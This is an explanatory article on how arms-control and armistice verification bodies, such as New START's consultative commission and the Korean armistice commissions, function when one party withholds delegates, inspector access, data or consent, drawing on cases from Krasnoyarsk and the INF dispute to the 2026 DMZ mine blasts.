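# How joint verification bodies function when one party withholds staff, access or cooperation

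## What a joint verification body is and how a party can withhold cooperation

On 28 November 2022, Russia told the United States that its delegates would not attend a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission due to open in Cairo the next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* (2022). The two countries used the commission to deal with problems in carrying out New START, their 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

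That commission is a joint verification body, meaning a commission, centre or inspectorate that the parties to an agreement set up to check whether they are all complying. Arms-control treaties and ceasefires often have one. All such bodies depend on the states they check to send delegates, issue inspectors' visas, fill in declarations and pay the bills, so a party can cripple the checking without building any forbidden weapons. Non-cooperation here means withholding staff, meetings, access, data or consent that the body needs, whether or not the party is also breaking the limits in the agreement.

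### From monitoring to response

Edward Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, the gathering of data relevant to an obligation, from verification, the political judgement of whether a party is meeting it. In ordinary usage "verification" covers both, as it does in the phrase "verification body". Responding to a party judged not to be meeting its obligation is a further step.

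Different people do these jobs. Inspectors and satellite analysts do the monitoring. Under the US–Russian treaties, an inspection team could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Ifft defends this rule on the grounds that it makes visits less confrontational and that a sound judgement may need information that inspectors cannot get at one site in one day.

In the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, each government judges for itself whether the other is complying. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, point out that these treaties created no autonomous organisation to collect data, settle disputes or enforce anything. If talks fail, the injured side acts alone, and its last resort is to leave the treaty.

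In treaties with many members, the parties judge compliance collectively. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, describes how concerns usually escalate. Technical staff raise small matters directly with the party. The head of the organisation or a member state takes larger ones to an executive council. From there, a case can go to the conference of all the parties and finally to the United Nations. Referral to the UN may not secure compliance, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding, a permanent member can veto a draft Security Council resolution, and states ignore many of the resolutions that pass.

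Under the handbook's test, a verification system needs a reasonable chance, not certainty, of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. A party can therefore seriously weaken verification by delaying inspectors, even if it eventually lets them in.

### Watching with and without the other side's help

National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it uses to check another state's compliance without that state's help. They remain available when cooperation stops because satellites need nobody's permission, and some treaties forbid the parties to interfere with them. But satellite images show little of what happens inside tunnels and large building complexes, and a party that knows it is being watched from overhead can work at night. Few states own such systems. A government that detects a violation may also refuse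 to show its proof, because the proof would reveal how it collects intelligence. Remote sensing is therefore more useful for informing a state's private judgement than for supporting a public accusation.

Managed access means agreed limits on what inspectors see, to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Hosts cover equipment, switch off certain computers, or admit inspectors only to some areas, which may be chosen at random. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could x-ray a missile canister at a resolution that showed the type of missile but not its design. Armies and chemical firms would be unlikely to accept inspection without such limits. But a reluctant host can also use them to justify refusing access, and drafters have tried to guard against that. The 1990 Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, let a host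 deny access to a sensitive point. The host then had to declare whether any treaty-limited item was inside and, if so, satisfy the inspectors that there were no more than the number declared.

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where monitored items are, which inspectors maintain through visits, seals, cameras and accounts. Suppose inspectors have sealed forty containers and pointed a camera at them. While the seals hold and the camera runs, occasional short visits are enough. If the host unplugs the camera in March, breaks the seals and doesn't readmit the inspectors until September, they can count the containers again and start a new record, but they cannot use it to establish where the contents were in the months between.

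### Four kinds of body

Joint verification bodies differ most in who supplies the staff and who decides.

A consultative commission is made up of diplomats and technical advisers from each party, who meet in private. It decides by agreement, so either side can block anything. The commission has no inspectors. Under New START, each country could send its own national teams on eighteen inspections a year, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal survey published for the American Society of International Law. The two countries used the commission to argue about procedures and complaints. The arrangement works well when both governments want the treaty to work. Ifft credits the commission for START, an earlier nuclear treaty, with more than 100 agreements and joint statements.

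A commission of neutral states takes its staff from countries outside the fighting. The Korean armistice of 1953 created one with Swedish, Swiss, Polish and Czechoslovak members. The neutrals investigate and report, and the warring parties decide how to respond. The parties also control the roads, ports and airfields that the neutrals need to inspect.

In a jointly staffed centre, officers from both parties work together, as Russian and Ukrainian officers did in eastern Ukraine from 2014. They pass complaints between the two sides, arrange local truces and help secure safe passage near the front. Neither party's officers can give orders to the other's, so the centre's decisions need the agreement of both commands.

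A standing inspectorate has its own international staff and a budget funded by its member states. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors monitor what states do, and a board of member states judges whether they have complied. When such a board decides by vote, the state under suspicion cannot block a finding just by objecting, though Ifft warns that multilateral bodies are often slow and sometimes work by consensus.

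### How cooperation stops

Withholding staff and cancelling meetings do most harm to a consultative commission, which consists of two delegations and cannot meet without both. New START required at least two sessions a year. Russia first described the Cairo session as postponed and then, the Arms Control Association reported, refused to reschedule it. These tactics harm a jointly staffed centre almost as much, because the remaining officers can record what happens on their own side but cannot reach anyone on the other. Neutral commissions and inspectorates keep their staff when a party stops taking part, unless a government recalls the neutral members it supplied or a host expels them.

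An inspectorate's staff come from outside the host country, so the host can stop them by refusing visas or entry. Some treaties also let a state reject individual inspectors or whole nationalities, which gives a hostile government a lawful way to shrink a team. A party may also complain that its own inspectors are being kept out. In 2022 Russia said that its inspectors could not get the papers they needed to travel to the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* reports that the State Department denied that sanctions prevented Russian inspections. It was hard for outsiders to tell whether Russia's inspectors were really being blocked or Russia was using the complaint as a pretext.

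Refusing access to particular sites hurts inspectorates most, followed by neutral commissions, because visits are the main service both provide. A host can also block a visit without refusing it outright. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe a range of tactics from excessive legalism through delay to open obstruction, and the host can stall at every step between the request for a visit and entry to the site.

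Disconnecting sensors also does the most harm to an inspectorate, which relies on cameras and seals to cover the long gaps between visits. Withholding data does wider damage. Inspectors use declarations to establish what they should find at a site, and without a declared figure they have nothing to compare their count of missiles with. By 1 February 2023 the United States and Russia had exchanged 25,449 notifications under New START and carried out 328 inspections, so most of the treaty's routine work was paperwork. Losing data does the most harm under two-party treaties, because they have no secretariat with information of its own.

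A party can weaken a joint verification body by withholding its dues or its consent to renew the body's mandate. An inspectorate can absorb the unpaid dues of a small member, but not easily those of a large one. A temporary monitoring mission is more vulnerable. If its mandate expires every few months and renewal needs consensus, a single party can close it by not agreeing to an extension.

Attending meetings without engaging is the hardest form of non-cooperation to prove. Delegates come, read out a denial and leave. Consultative commissions are especially vulnerable to this because they meet in private and can do nothing without agreement. Podvig and Woolf conclude from three disputes that success often depends more on politics than on technical evidence, and that the process works best when both governments want to avoid a quarrel. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe a rarer tactic, in which a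 state that is cheating cooperates with the verification system so that it can claim to have been found compliant.

### Non-cooperation and breach of the limits

A party can refuse inspection and still keep its weapons within the agreed numbers, as Russia claimed to do under New START. It blocked inspections from August 2022 and stayed away from the treaty's commission, but promised to respect the numerical limits. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in noncompliance on two counts, the blocked inspections and the missed commission session. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017, revised February 2024) notes that the United States had not found a material breach of the central limits.

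Ifft sorts violations by seriousness. Missed deadlines, incomplete data and unpaid contributions belong among the technical or unintentional ones. Other violations have little substance but become politically important, and a few could alter a military balance. Much non-cooperation looks like the mildest kind when each item is taken alone, but it accumulates. After enough missed visits and missing declarations, the other parties can no longer tell whether a grave violation is under way, and "no evidence of a breach" means very little.

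Some refusals are lawful. The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty allowed a party to refuse a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site that another party finds suspicious. New START let a party temporarily exempt facilities from inspection, and Russia invoked that clause for all of its facilities. The State Department replied that the clause covered specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had named none. This seems like the better reading, because exempting every facility would nullify the duty to admit inspectors.

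Refusing a compulsory inspection may itself be a violation, and UNIDIR and VERTIC say that others will also take it as an implicit admission of guilt. But refusal does not reliably indicate guilt, because states also refuse to protect secrets, out of pride, or to gain leverage in another dispute. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, explained the Cairo postponement partly by the war in Ukraine.

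### What the law allows

The starting point is Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work: parties must perform a treaty in good faith. Verification clauses are as binding as the rest. (The United States never ratified the convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law.)

A state that no longer wants the obligation may withdraw if the treaty has a withdrawal clause or all the other parties consent. Without either, it may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Non-cooperation appeals partly because the state remains a party and still benefits from whatever the others owe it.

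Under Article 60, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to terminate the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. In a treaty with many members, the others can do so by unanimous agreement. A specially affected party can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, and any party can suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties may well meet that last condition. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty without legal ground or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". This wording is not limited to the treaty's central limits, so a total refusal of inspection arguably qualifies, though one late declaration would not.

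The convention also requires a party invoking one of these grounds to notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. President Putin announced Russia's suspension of New START on 21 February 2023, and the State Department dates the claimed suspension from 28 February. Russia alleged a material breach by the United States and a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 allows the second ground only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of consent and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot invoke a change that its own breach caused. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and held that the treaty still bound Russia.

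The United States could have suspended the treaty in turn, but that would have released Russia from the inspections the United States wanted to restore. It chose countermeasures instead, which are acts that would normally breach a state's own obligations but that the law excuses because they respond to an earlier wrong. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN's expert body for codifying international law, treats countermeasures as separate from suspension under Article 60, because the obligation survives and the injured state only withholds performance for a time. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its measures may target only the responsible state, must aim to bring that state back into compliance and not to punish it, and must be reversible as far as possible. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* also requires them to be commensurate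 with the injury. There is usually no judge available to rule on the original breach, so a state that misreads it acts at its own risk and may become the wrongdoer.

In March 2023, the United States began withholding its twice-yearly data. According to the Arms Control Association, in June it also stopped daily notifications, barred inspections on its territory and began withholding telemetry, the flight data from missile tests. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) defended these steps as proportionate and reversible. They did not restore Russia's cooperation, and at the end of 2024 Russia was still not admitting inspectors or convening the commission, according to the department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).

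## Korea: armistice commissions with absent members

In 1956 the US-led UN Command in Korea responded to obstruction by suspending some of its own inspection duties and saying it would resume them when the other side complied, much as Washington did with Russia in 2023. Inspections in Korea never resumed. The two commissions set up under the armistice still exist, although North Korea and China left one in the 1990s and North Korea no longer deals with the other.

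The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the fighting in the Korean War. The UN Command, the coalition that had fought for South Korea, signed for one side, and the North Korean army and the Chinese People's Volunteers signed for the other. South Korea did not sign. Both sides withdrew two kilometres from a Military Demarcation Line, leaving a Demilitarised Zone between them. Paragraph 13(c) of the agreement banned reinforcements, though each side could rotate up to 35,000 troops a month, man for man. Paragraph 13(d) banned additional weapons but allowed each side to replace worn-out ones piece for piece with the same type.

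### Two commissions without a casting vote

The *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953), available in full in "The World and Japan" Database, sets up a Military Armistice Commission of ten senior officers, five from each side, to supervise the armistice and settle violations by negotiation. Ten joint observer teams, each drawn half from each side, investigated incidents in the Demilitarised Zone and the Han River estuary. Either side's senior member could send out up to half of the available teams on his own authority, so neither side could prevent an investigation from starting. But the commission had no chairman to break a tie, so it could not find against a side unless some of that side's own officers agreed. Even then it could only report to the two commanders, who were responsible for punishing their own troops.

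The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, and the northern side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's combat forces had not fought in Korea, and Poland and Czechoslovakia were Soviet allies. The commission used twenty inspection teams to check compliance with the limits on troops and weapons. Five were stationed at ports of entry in the South, including Inchon and Pusan, and five at ports of entry in the North, including Sinuiju and Manpo on the Chinese border. The other ten were mobile and could investigate reported violations outside the Demilitarised Zone.

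The neutral commission could act with as few as one member from each of its two pairs of countries, Sweden and Switzerland, and Poland and Czechoslovakia, as long as both pairs had equal numbers present. Each pair also supplied half the officers on every inspection team. A team reported as a whole, and a report from individual members counted as "informational only". Swiss inspectors could therefore tell the Military Armistice Commission what they had seen, but they could not make it a team finding without their Polish or Czechoslovak colleagues. The Military Armistice Commission also had to wait for the neutral commission's evaluation before taking final action on a team's report.

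### Inspectors who saw only what the host announced

The neutral commission first met on 1 August 1953, and its teams had trouble in the North that same month. Jonsson (2006) reports in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* that the teams had to announce inspections two hours ahead. The North Koreans would not show original documents, so inspectors checked trains against their hosts' own list. At Manpo they examined about four trains a week, and the results always matched the North Korean figures exactly. Other ports of entry had no traffic. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, visited Sinuiju in November 1953 with a party of about thirty and found many boxes of apples at one railway station and scrap metal at another.

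A perfect match under these conditions is weak evidence of compliance, because the host chose what the inspectors could compare. It is not evidence of smuggling either. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, later wrote that there was strong evidence that North Korea had brought in military aircraft away from the designated ports. He had worked for one of the parties, but the inspection system could not have ruled out his claim. Grafström thought effective control would need about a hundred inspection sites instead of five. With only five, inspectors could not have watched most of the North's roads and railways even if it had cooperated fully.

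The mobile teams were supposed to investigate suspicions of this kind. On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked for one to visit Uiju airfield, where it believed North Korea had hidden jet fighters brought in by container after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members first refused to send a team, then delayed it by objecting to the wording of the request. When the team arrived, it inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area and found no containers. The Swiss member wanted to know whether the fighters at the base had been there during the war, which the armistice allowed, or had come later. He asked for the base's flight journal, but the commander refused. The Czechoslovaks proposed reporting that the aircraft dated from the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign this, and the commission sent no report.

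In August 1953 the northern side asked for an investigation into whether the UN Command was obstructing the North Korean Red Cross in three prisoner-of-war camps in the South. The commission's members could not agree on the result of that inquiry either. By the end of the year the commission had used only four of its ten mobile teams, and it later cut the total to six.

Inspection went better in the South at first. A Swedish defence history that Jonsson cites describes the southern side's reporting as quick and "probably fair", though Grafström found the UN Command careless with its paperwork on weapons. From April 1954 the South imposed restrictions like those in the North, withholding original documents and requiring inspectors to apply before checking troop rotations. The UN Command later said it had cooperated fully throughout.

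The head of the Swiss delegation in 1956 disagreed. His final report, published as Real (2023), *Tätigkeit der schweizerischen Delegation in der Neutralen Überwachungskommission in Korea, Februar-September 1956*, describes "massive" restrictions at the southern ports. The UN Command, which had handed much of the running of the ports to South Korean services, justified the restrictions as security measures to prevent clashes with South Koreans hostile to the inspectors. The UN Command sometimes offered a helicopter inspection instead of a ground check. Real accepted the security concerns as genuine but thought the result was barely compatible with the armistice. The Poles and Czechoslovaks rarely exploited the point, and he supposed that they wanted to preserve the commission no matter what. His criticism carries some weight because Switzerland had itself wanted to scale down the inspections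 and had nothing to gain by defending them.

### The UN Command ends inspection, then the weapons limit

American commanders had long wanted to end the system. In early 1955 the head of the UN Command recommended dissolving the neutral commission and lifting the limits on troops and weapons, unilaterally if necessary. The Defense Department fully supported him, according to the reply of 5 February (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief*, 1955). The State Department thought the step politically and legally undesirable at that time. South Korea's government was even more hostile, and around the new year its police chief had urged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave because he could not guarantee their safety.

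Sweden and Switzerland also thought the commission useless, but they resisted American pressure to withdraw because they feared that leaving on American terms would damage their relations with the communist states. They agreed to smaller reductions instead, and by September 1955 only six fixed teams remained.

On 31 May 1956 General Robert Gard, the UN Command's senior member, told the Military Armistice Commission that the command would suspend the provisions governing neutral inspection in the South. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* records his condition that the suspension would last "during the time that your side continues in default". Gard pointed out that the North had filed 162 reports on combat material, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the UN Command had filed 1,969 in the same period. He also blamed the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors for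 blocking visits in the North.

The command's legal argument resembled the modern law of countermeasures. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the command's August 1956 report to the United Nations, the command called the suspension a "remedial step" against a party that had broken its side of a contract. The suspension was provisional and at first left the weapons limit in force. But under the armistice, its terms were to stand until both sides agreed to change them, and Jonsson concludes that the suspension violated this rule. The command also restricted inspectors at its own ports while complaining of obstruction. Real adds that most of the conduct the command cited against the Poles and Czechoslovaks dated from before the second half of 1955. He thought the neutral commission had neither the authority nor enough evidence to judge the command's justification.

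Gard's order to withdraw the inspectors reached the neutral commission on the evening of 8 June and took effect the next day. After midnight, the commission's four members voted unanimously to recall every team from both the North and the South, so one party's decision ended inspection on both sides. The northern side protested, but it had already accepted a temporary withdrawal because it wanted the commission to survive.

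A year later the UN Command abandoned the weapons limit as well. *The Journal of Soviet Ambassador to the DPRK A. M. Puzanov* (Puzanov, 1957) records that on 11 June 1957 North Korea's foreign minister, Nam Il, told friendly ambassadors that the Americans might soon try to "legalize" bringing new weapons into the South. Ten days later the UN Command announced that it no longer considered itself bound by paragraph 13(d), which set the limit. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on that meeting, the Command would remain free of the limit until the military balance was restored and the North showed itself willing to comply. The northern delegate accused the Americans of turning the South into a base for atomic warfare. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had said in May that the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea.

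The UN Command based this second step on alleged violations that the suspended inspections might have helped confirm or disprove. Jonsson reports that American officials readily agreed that Poland and Czechoslovakia were hostile but found it harder to prove that the North had broken the armistice. The northern build-up may have been large, but a party that stops inspections because the other side is cheating loses its best chance of proving the cheating to neutral observers.

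The neutral commission shrank to an office in the Demilitarised Zone. The Swiss delegation went from 96 people to 14 on the day of the suspension. The commission compiled the two sides' daily reports on troops and weapons, but no longer had figures from its own teams to check them against. When the UN Command stopped reporting weapons in June 1957, the Swedes and Swiss wanted to drop weapons from the commission's work, and the Poles and Czechoslovaks objected. From July the commission evaluated only troop movements.

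Real had tried to have the Military Armistice Commission define the neutral commission's new duties. The Poles and Czechoslovaks opposed the idea and the Swedes would not support it, so the neutral commission continued without an agreed mandate. It survived partly because at least one of those involved thought each alternative was worse. Switzerland felt bound by its neutrality and its promise to both sides, and Jonsson finds that after 1957 both North and South wanted the commission to stay.

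### The northern seats empty

The Military Armistice Commission met at Panmunjom, in the Demilitarised Zone, for more than three decades, often just to trade accusations. In March 1991 the UN Command appointed a South Korean general as its senior member. North Korea refused to deal with him on the ground that South Korea had never signed the armistice, and it stopped attending full meetings. The armistice text gives this objection little support, since it lets the UN commander appoint his five officers and does not restrict their nationality. But the commission had no chairman or outside judge who could rule on the point, so North Korea's absence settled the matter in practice.

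The neutral commission lost its northern nominees soon afterwards. Czechoslovakia split in 1993, and North Korea would not accept the Czech Republic as its successor, so the Czech delegation left. In 1994, during a dispute with nuclear inspectors, North Korea withdrew its own officers from the Military Armistice Commission. China recalled its delegation later that year at North Korea's request. North Korea forced the Polish delegation out of Panmunjom in early 1995. It wanted a peace treaty with the United States to replace the armistice, and by then it saw little use in commissions whose existence implied that the armistice was working.

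Poland has remained a member, but its officers now travel to the southern side only for occasional meetings. Swedish and Swiss officers live at Panmunjom all year and observe the UN Command's activities and investigations in the South. They also leave reports in a box for the North Korean army, which has not collected them since the 1990s. The member states' ambassadors continue the political work, and DVIDS's *UNC Commander holds first Ambassador Roundtable of 2026* (2026) describes them joining the UN Command's monthly meeting in Seoul in January 2026.

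Under the 1953 quorum rule, the resident Swedish and Swiss members cannot act as a commission because nobody from the other pair is present. A visiting Pole sitting with one of them would satisfy the rule on paper but achieve little, because the neutral commission reports to a Military Armistice Commission that no longer has members from the northern side. The Swedes and Swiss are more useful as outside witnesses to the UN Command's conduct. They have direct access to the people and places involved in an incident and can say whether the Command investigated it properly.

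### The Kaesong liaison office

In September 2018 the two Koreas opened a liaison office in the North Korean city of Kaesong, where officials from both governments worked in one building. The office was set up for daily contact and had no inspectors, so it had no other work to continue when the North Korean staff left. They withdrew on 22 March 2019, saying only that they were acting on orders from above. A summit between Kim Jong Un and Donald Trump had collapsed three weeks earlier without any relief from sanctions, and many in Seoul saw the withdrawal as pressure on South Korea to do more. The South Korean government expressed regret, kept its own staff in the building and asked the North to come back. Some of the North Korean staff returned on 25 March.

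The South Korean staff left the office in January 2020 because of the coronavirus, and on 16 June North Korea blew up the empty building. It said it was punishing Seoul for letting defectors send propaganda leaflets across the border. Seoul, which had already begun to act against the senders, called the demolition senseless and held the North responsible. In 2019 the southern staff had been able to keep the office open by themselves for a few days, but they had no work to do without their northern counterparts. The Swedish and Swiss officers at Panmunjom, by contrast, can at least observe the southern side.

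### The mine explosions of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, two mines exploded in the southern half of the Demilitarised Zone near Paju, injuring three South Korean soldiers. VOA's *Why a mine blast in Demilitarized Zone fuels tensions between the Koreas* reports that the soldiers were opening a route so that the UN Command could examine an area where it suspected North Korean mines. Under the armistice, either side could have sent to the site a joint observer team, half of it North Korean and Chinese. Instead, the investigators came only from the southern side. The Korea Times' *S. Korean military, UNC conduct joint probe on DMZ blast site* (2026) describes a party of about forty that included South Korean troops and staff from the UN Command's part of the Military Armistice Commission.

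Their physical evidence was good. They recovered an intact North Korean mine from deep enough underground to suggest that someone had buried it rather than that floodwater had carried it there. The North has used this type of mine since 1969, according to The Korea Times' *Questions remain over when NK mines were planted in DMZ* (2026). Tests found explosive but no steel fragments on the injured soldiers' helmets and body armour, which pointed away from South Korean mines. VOA reports that later tests matched resin from the soldiers' wounds and clothing to North Korean-made mines recovered earlier.

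The UN Command announced a narrower conclusion than South Korea did. On 30 September it said that investigators had found an active North Korean mine south of the line and that a violation had occurred (The Korea Times, *UN Command says Armistice Agreement violation occurred over DMZ mine blast*, 2026). South Korea's military concluded on 5 October that deliberately planted North Korean mines had caused the explosions. The command's caution was sensible, because investigators could no longer tell from the two exploded mines how they had been laid. A mine still in the ground is enough to show a breach of the rule against hostile acts in the zone if the North put it there after the armistice.

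When the mines were laid, and why, remained uncertain. Soil and roots suggested that the intact mine might have been there for more than a year, and officials had noticed changes in the ground nearby in September 2025. Because investigators could not question the North Korean units opposite or read their minelaying records, they could not tell whether the mines were meant for South Korean patrols or were part of the North's work to fortify the border. North Korea denied any involvement and called the findings a fabrication.

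The boundary's exact location was open to dispute. South Korea's measurements put the mines about ten metres south of the line, but VOA reports that only about 200 of the line's original 1,292 markers can still be identified. South Korea uses a 2004 map, the UN Command uses a 2016 survey, and North Korea may use a third version. Supervising the markers was one of the Military Armistice Commission's original tasks. If it had officers from both sides, it could resurvey the line after each side had agreed to accept the result. Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, dismissed a proposal to discuss measuring the line.

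A half-staffed commission can still certify what is on the ground it can reach and how the cooperating side has behaved there. It cannot certify that the absent party is complying, and its findings against that party will look partisan unless outsiders have seen the evidence. This is a particular problem for the UN Command, which takes direction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The remaining members also cannot negotiate a remedy by themselves. The command said it was addressing the mine violation through "established Armistice mechanisms", but *UNC's future plan on NK mine blast issue under wraps* (Yi, 2026) reports that the command was still not disclosing its plans on 8 October. South Korea was considering an appeal to the UN Security Council and had cleared the minefield itself.

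Even this limited work depends on South Korea's consent. Seo (2026), in *UNC officials blast proposed DMZ access bills as 'completely at odds'*, reports a dispute in January over bills that would let Seoul admit civilians to the southern half of the zone for activities such as religious ceremonies and nature visits. South Korea's government regards non-military access as a matter of sovereignty and complains that the UN Command has blocked peaceful projects, including a delivery of influenza medicine to the North in 2019. The command says that the armistice gives its commander sole authority over entry, and that the bills would leave him responsible for incidents involving people he had not admitted. One of its officials said that if the bills passed, it would be logical to conclude that South Korea had removed itself from the armistice.

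## US–Russian treaty commissions from the ABM Treaty to New START

The commissions that the United States set up with the Soviet Union and later Russia had no neutral members, so they could not meet if one delegation stayed away. In Korea, Swedish and Swiss officers remained after the northern side left the armistice commissions, and they could at least observe the South.

The design of the US–Russian treaty commissions changed little in forty years. Each government appoints a commissioner, and the two can make a decision only by signing the same text. For example, a February 2012 agreement on demonstrations connected with missile-test data, published by the US Defense Department, ends with a signature line for each country's commissioner.

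*New START ABA*, the US State Department's article-by-article analysis of the 2010 treaty, traces New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission to three earlier commissions. Either side could demand a session and put any compliance question on the agenda. Each side paid its own costs, and the work was confidential. The two commissioners could adjust the treaty's procedures by themselves, but according to the State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), they could not change its substantive rights and obligations. Such changes required an amendment and the US Senate's consent.

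Most of the commissions' work was routine. For example, the commission for START, New START's predecessor, agreed on how to confirm the dimensions of a submarine missile's first stage and on whether diplomats could meet inspectors at the airport. Secrecy lets officers discuss classified equipment and lets a government correct a mistake without public embarrassment. It also protects a government that is stalling, because outsiders cannot see which side is refusing to answer.

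### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The oldest of these bodies, the Standing Consultative Commission, served the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. It met at least twice a year, usually in Geneva, and handled small problems well. In 1976, for example, the Soviet side admitted to the commission that it was late in dismantling some old missile launchers, and then finished the work.

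In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a defence of its interior. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet delegates replied that it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty exempted from the rule.

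The satellite pictures settled where the radar was and which way it pointed, but the two sides still disagreed about its purpose. American officials pointed out that it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and was badly placed for tracking satellites. The commission had no power to send anyone to inspect it. By 1985 the Reagan administration had declared the radar a violation, while Moscow kept to its explanation and complained in return about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

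The two governments made progress on the dispute only after they took it outside the commission. In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group of US congressmen walk around the unfinished radar, and the next month it halted construction. The Reagan administration then said that it would sign no new treaty on strategic arms while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle it without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty and that even the country's leaders had needed years to learn the whole truth.

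Soviet delegates kept coming to Geneva throughout the dispute. Washington could press its complaint there, but it could not get an admission that the delegates' superiors were unwilling to make. The outcome changed because a new Soviet leadership wanted another treaty more than it wanted to keep the radar.

### The Special Verification Commission and a disputed missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its Special Verification Commission had to meet if either side asked, but the treaty set no minimum number of sessions. Inspections ended in 2001, and the commission met in 2003 but not again for thirteen years.

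In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a ground-launched cruise missile within the banned range. It called the commission back into session in Geneva in November 2016, and delegates from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also attended as successors to the Soviet Union. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of other violations, including installing launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. Another session in December 2017 also failed to resolve the dispute.

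This case was harder than Krasnoyarsk because inspectors cannot determine a missile's range by looking at it. The American evidence came from intelligence on flight tests, and the United States was reluctant to reveal how it had collected that intelligence. For several years Russia said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After the United States publicly named the missile as the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that it existed but said its range was under 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers a launcher and a missile canister. The Americans stayed away, arguing that a stationary exhibit could not prove how far the missile flew. They were right, but an ordinary inspection would have had the same limitation. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

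In both disputes the commission failed even though the accused government attended its meetings. Under New START, one government stopped attending.

### What New START let each side see

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The warhead cap was the hardest to check because satellites can be used to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the earlier START treaty had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher, so counting launchers gave an upper limit on warheads. New START counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile, though it counted every bomber as one warhead whatever it carried.

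Inspectors checked the declared warhead numbers by sampling. On arrival at a missile or submarine base, they received the declared number for every deployed missile there and chose one missile to open. The host could cover each re-entry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead, after letting the inspectors look at the empty covers. The inspectors then counted the covered shapes. If they found a missile in a launcher that the host had declared empty, they could count its warheads too.

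Each side could make ten such visits to operational bases a year, enough to check ten of several hundred missiles. If a government secretly added a warhead to one missile in ten, ten random checks would miss every overloaded missile about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). The inspections worked mainly as a deterrent, because a government that cheated on any significant scale ran a real risk of exposure every year.

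Another eight visits a year covered storage sites, repair plants, test ranges and places where one side had scrapped or converted weapons. Once the inspectors named one of these sites, the host had an hour to stop removing treaty-limited items from it. The team leader wrote a factual report that noted any ambiguities, and the host could add clarifications. Each government kept one of the two originals. Nobody else received a copy, so any disagreement about what the inspectors had seen could go only to the commission.

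The treaty required each side to give the other a database of its forces twice a year, which inspectors could check against what they saw. Between these exchanges, each side notified the other when a missile, launcher or bomber moved or changed status. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, so American inspectors could follow a particular missile through the notifications and look for its number during a visit.

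By 1 February 2023, the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notifications, nearly six a day over the treaty's life. Besides these and the 328 inspections, *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* records 42 data exchanges and 19 meetings of the commission. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that each country used all 18 of its inspections in the first year. They evidently continued to do so, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, since the Arms Control Association gives a total of 252 inspections by February 2018, equal to seven years at the full rate of 36 a year.

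### From a pandemic pause to suspension

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to stop inspections because of the coronavirus. They kept exchanging data and notifications, and from mid-2021 they discussed how to resume inspections. The commission met for the last time in October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*, four months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

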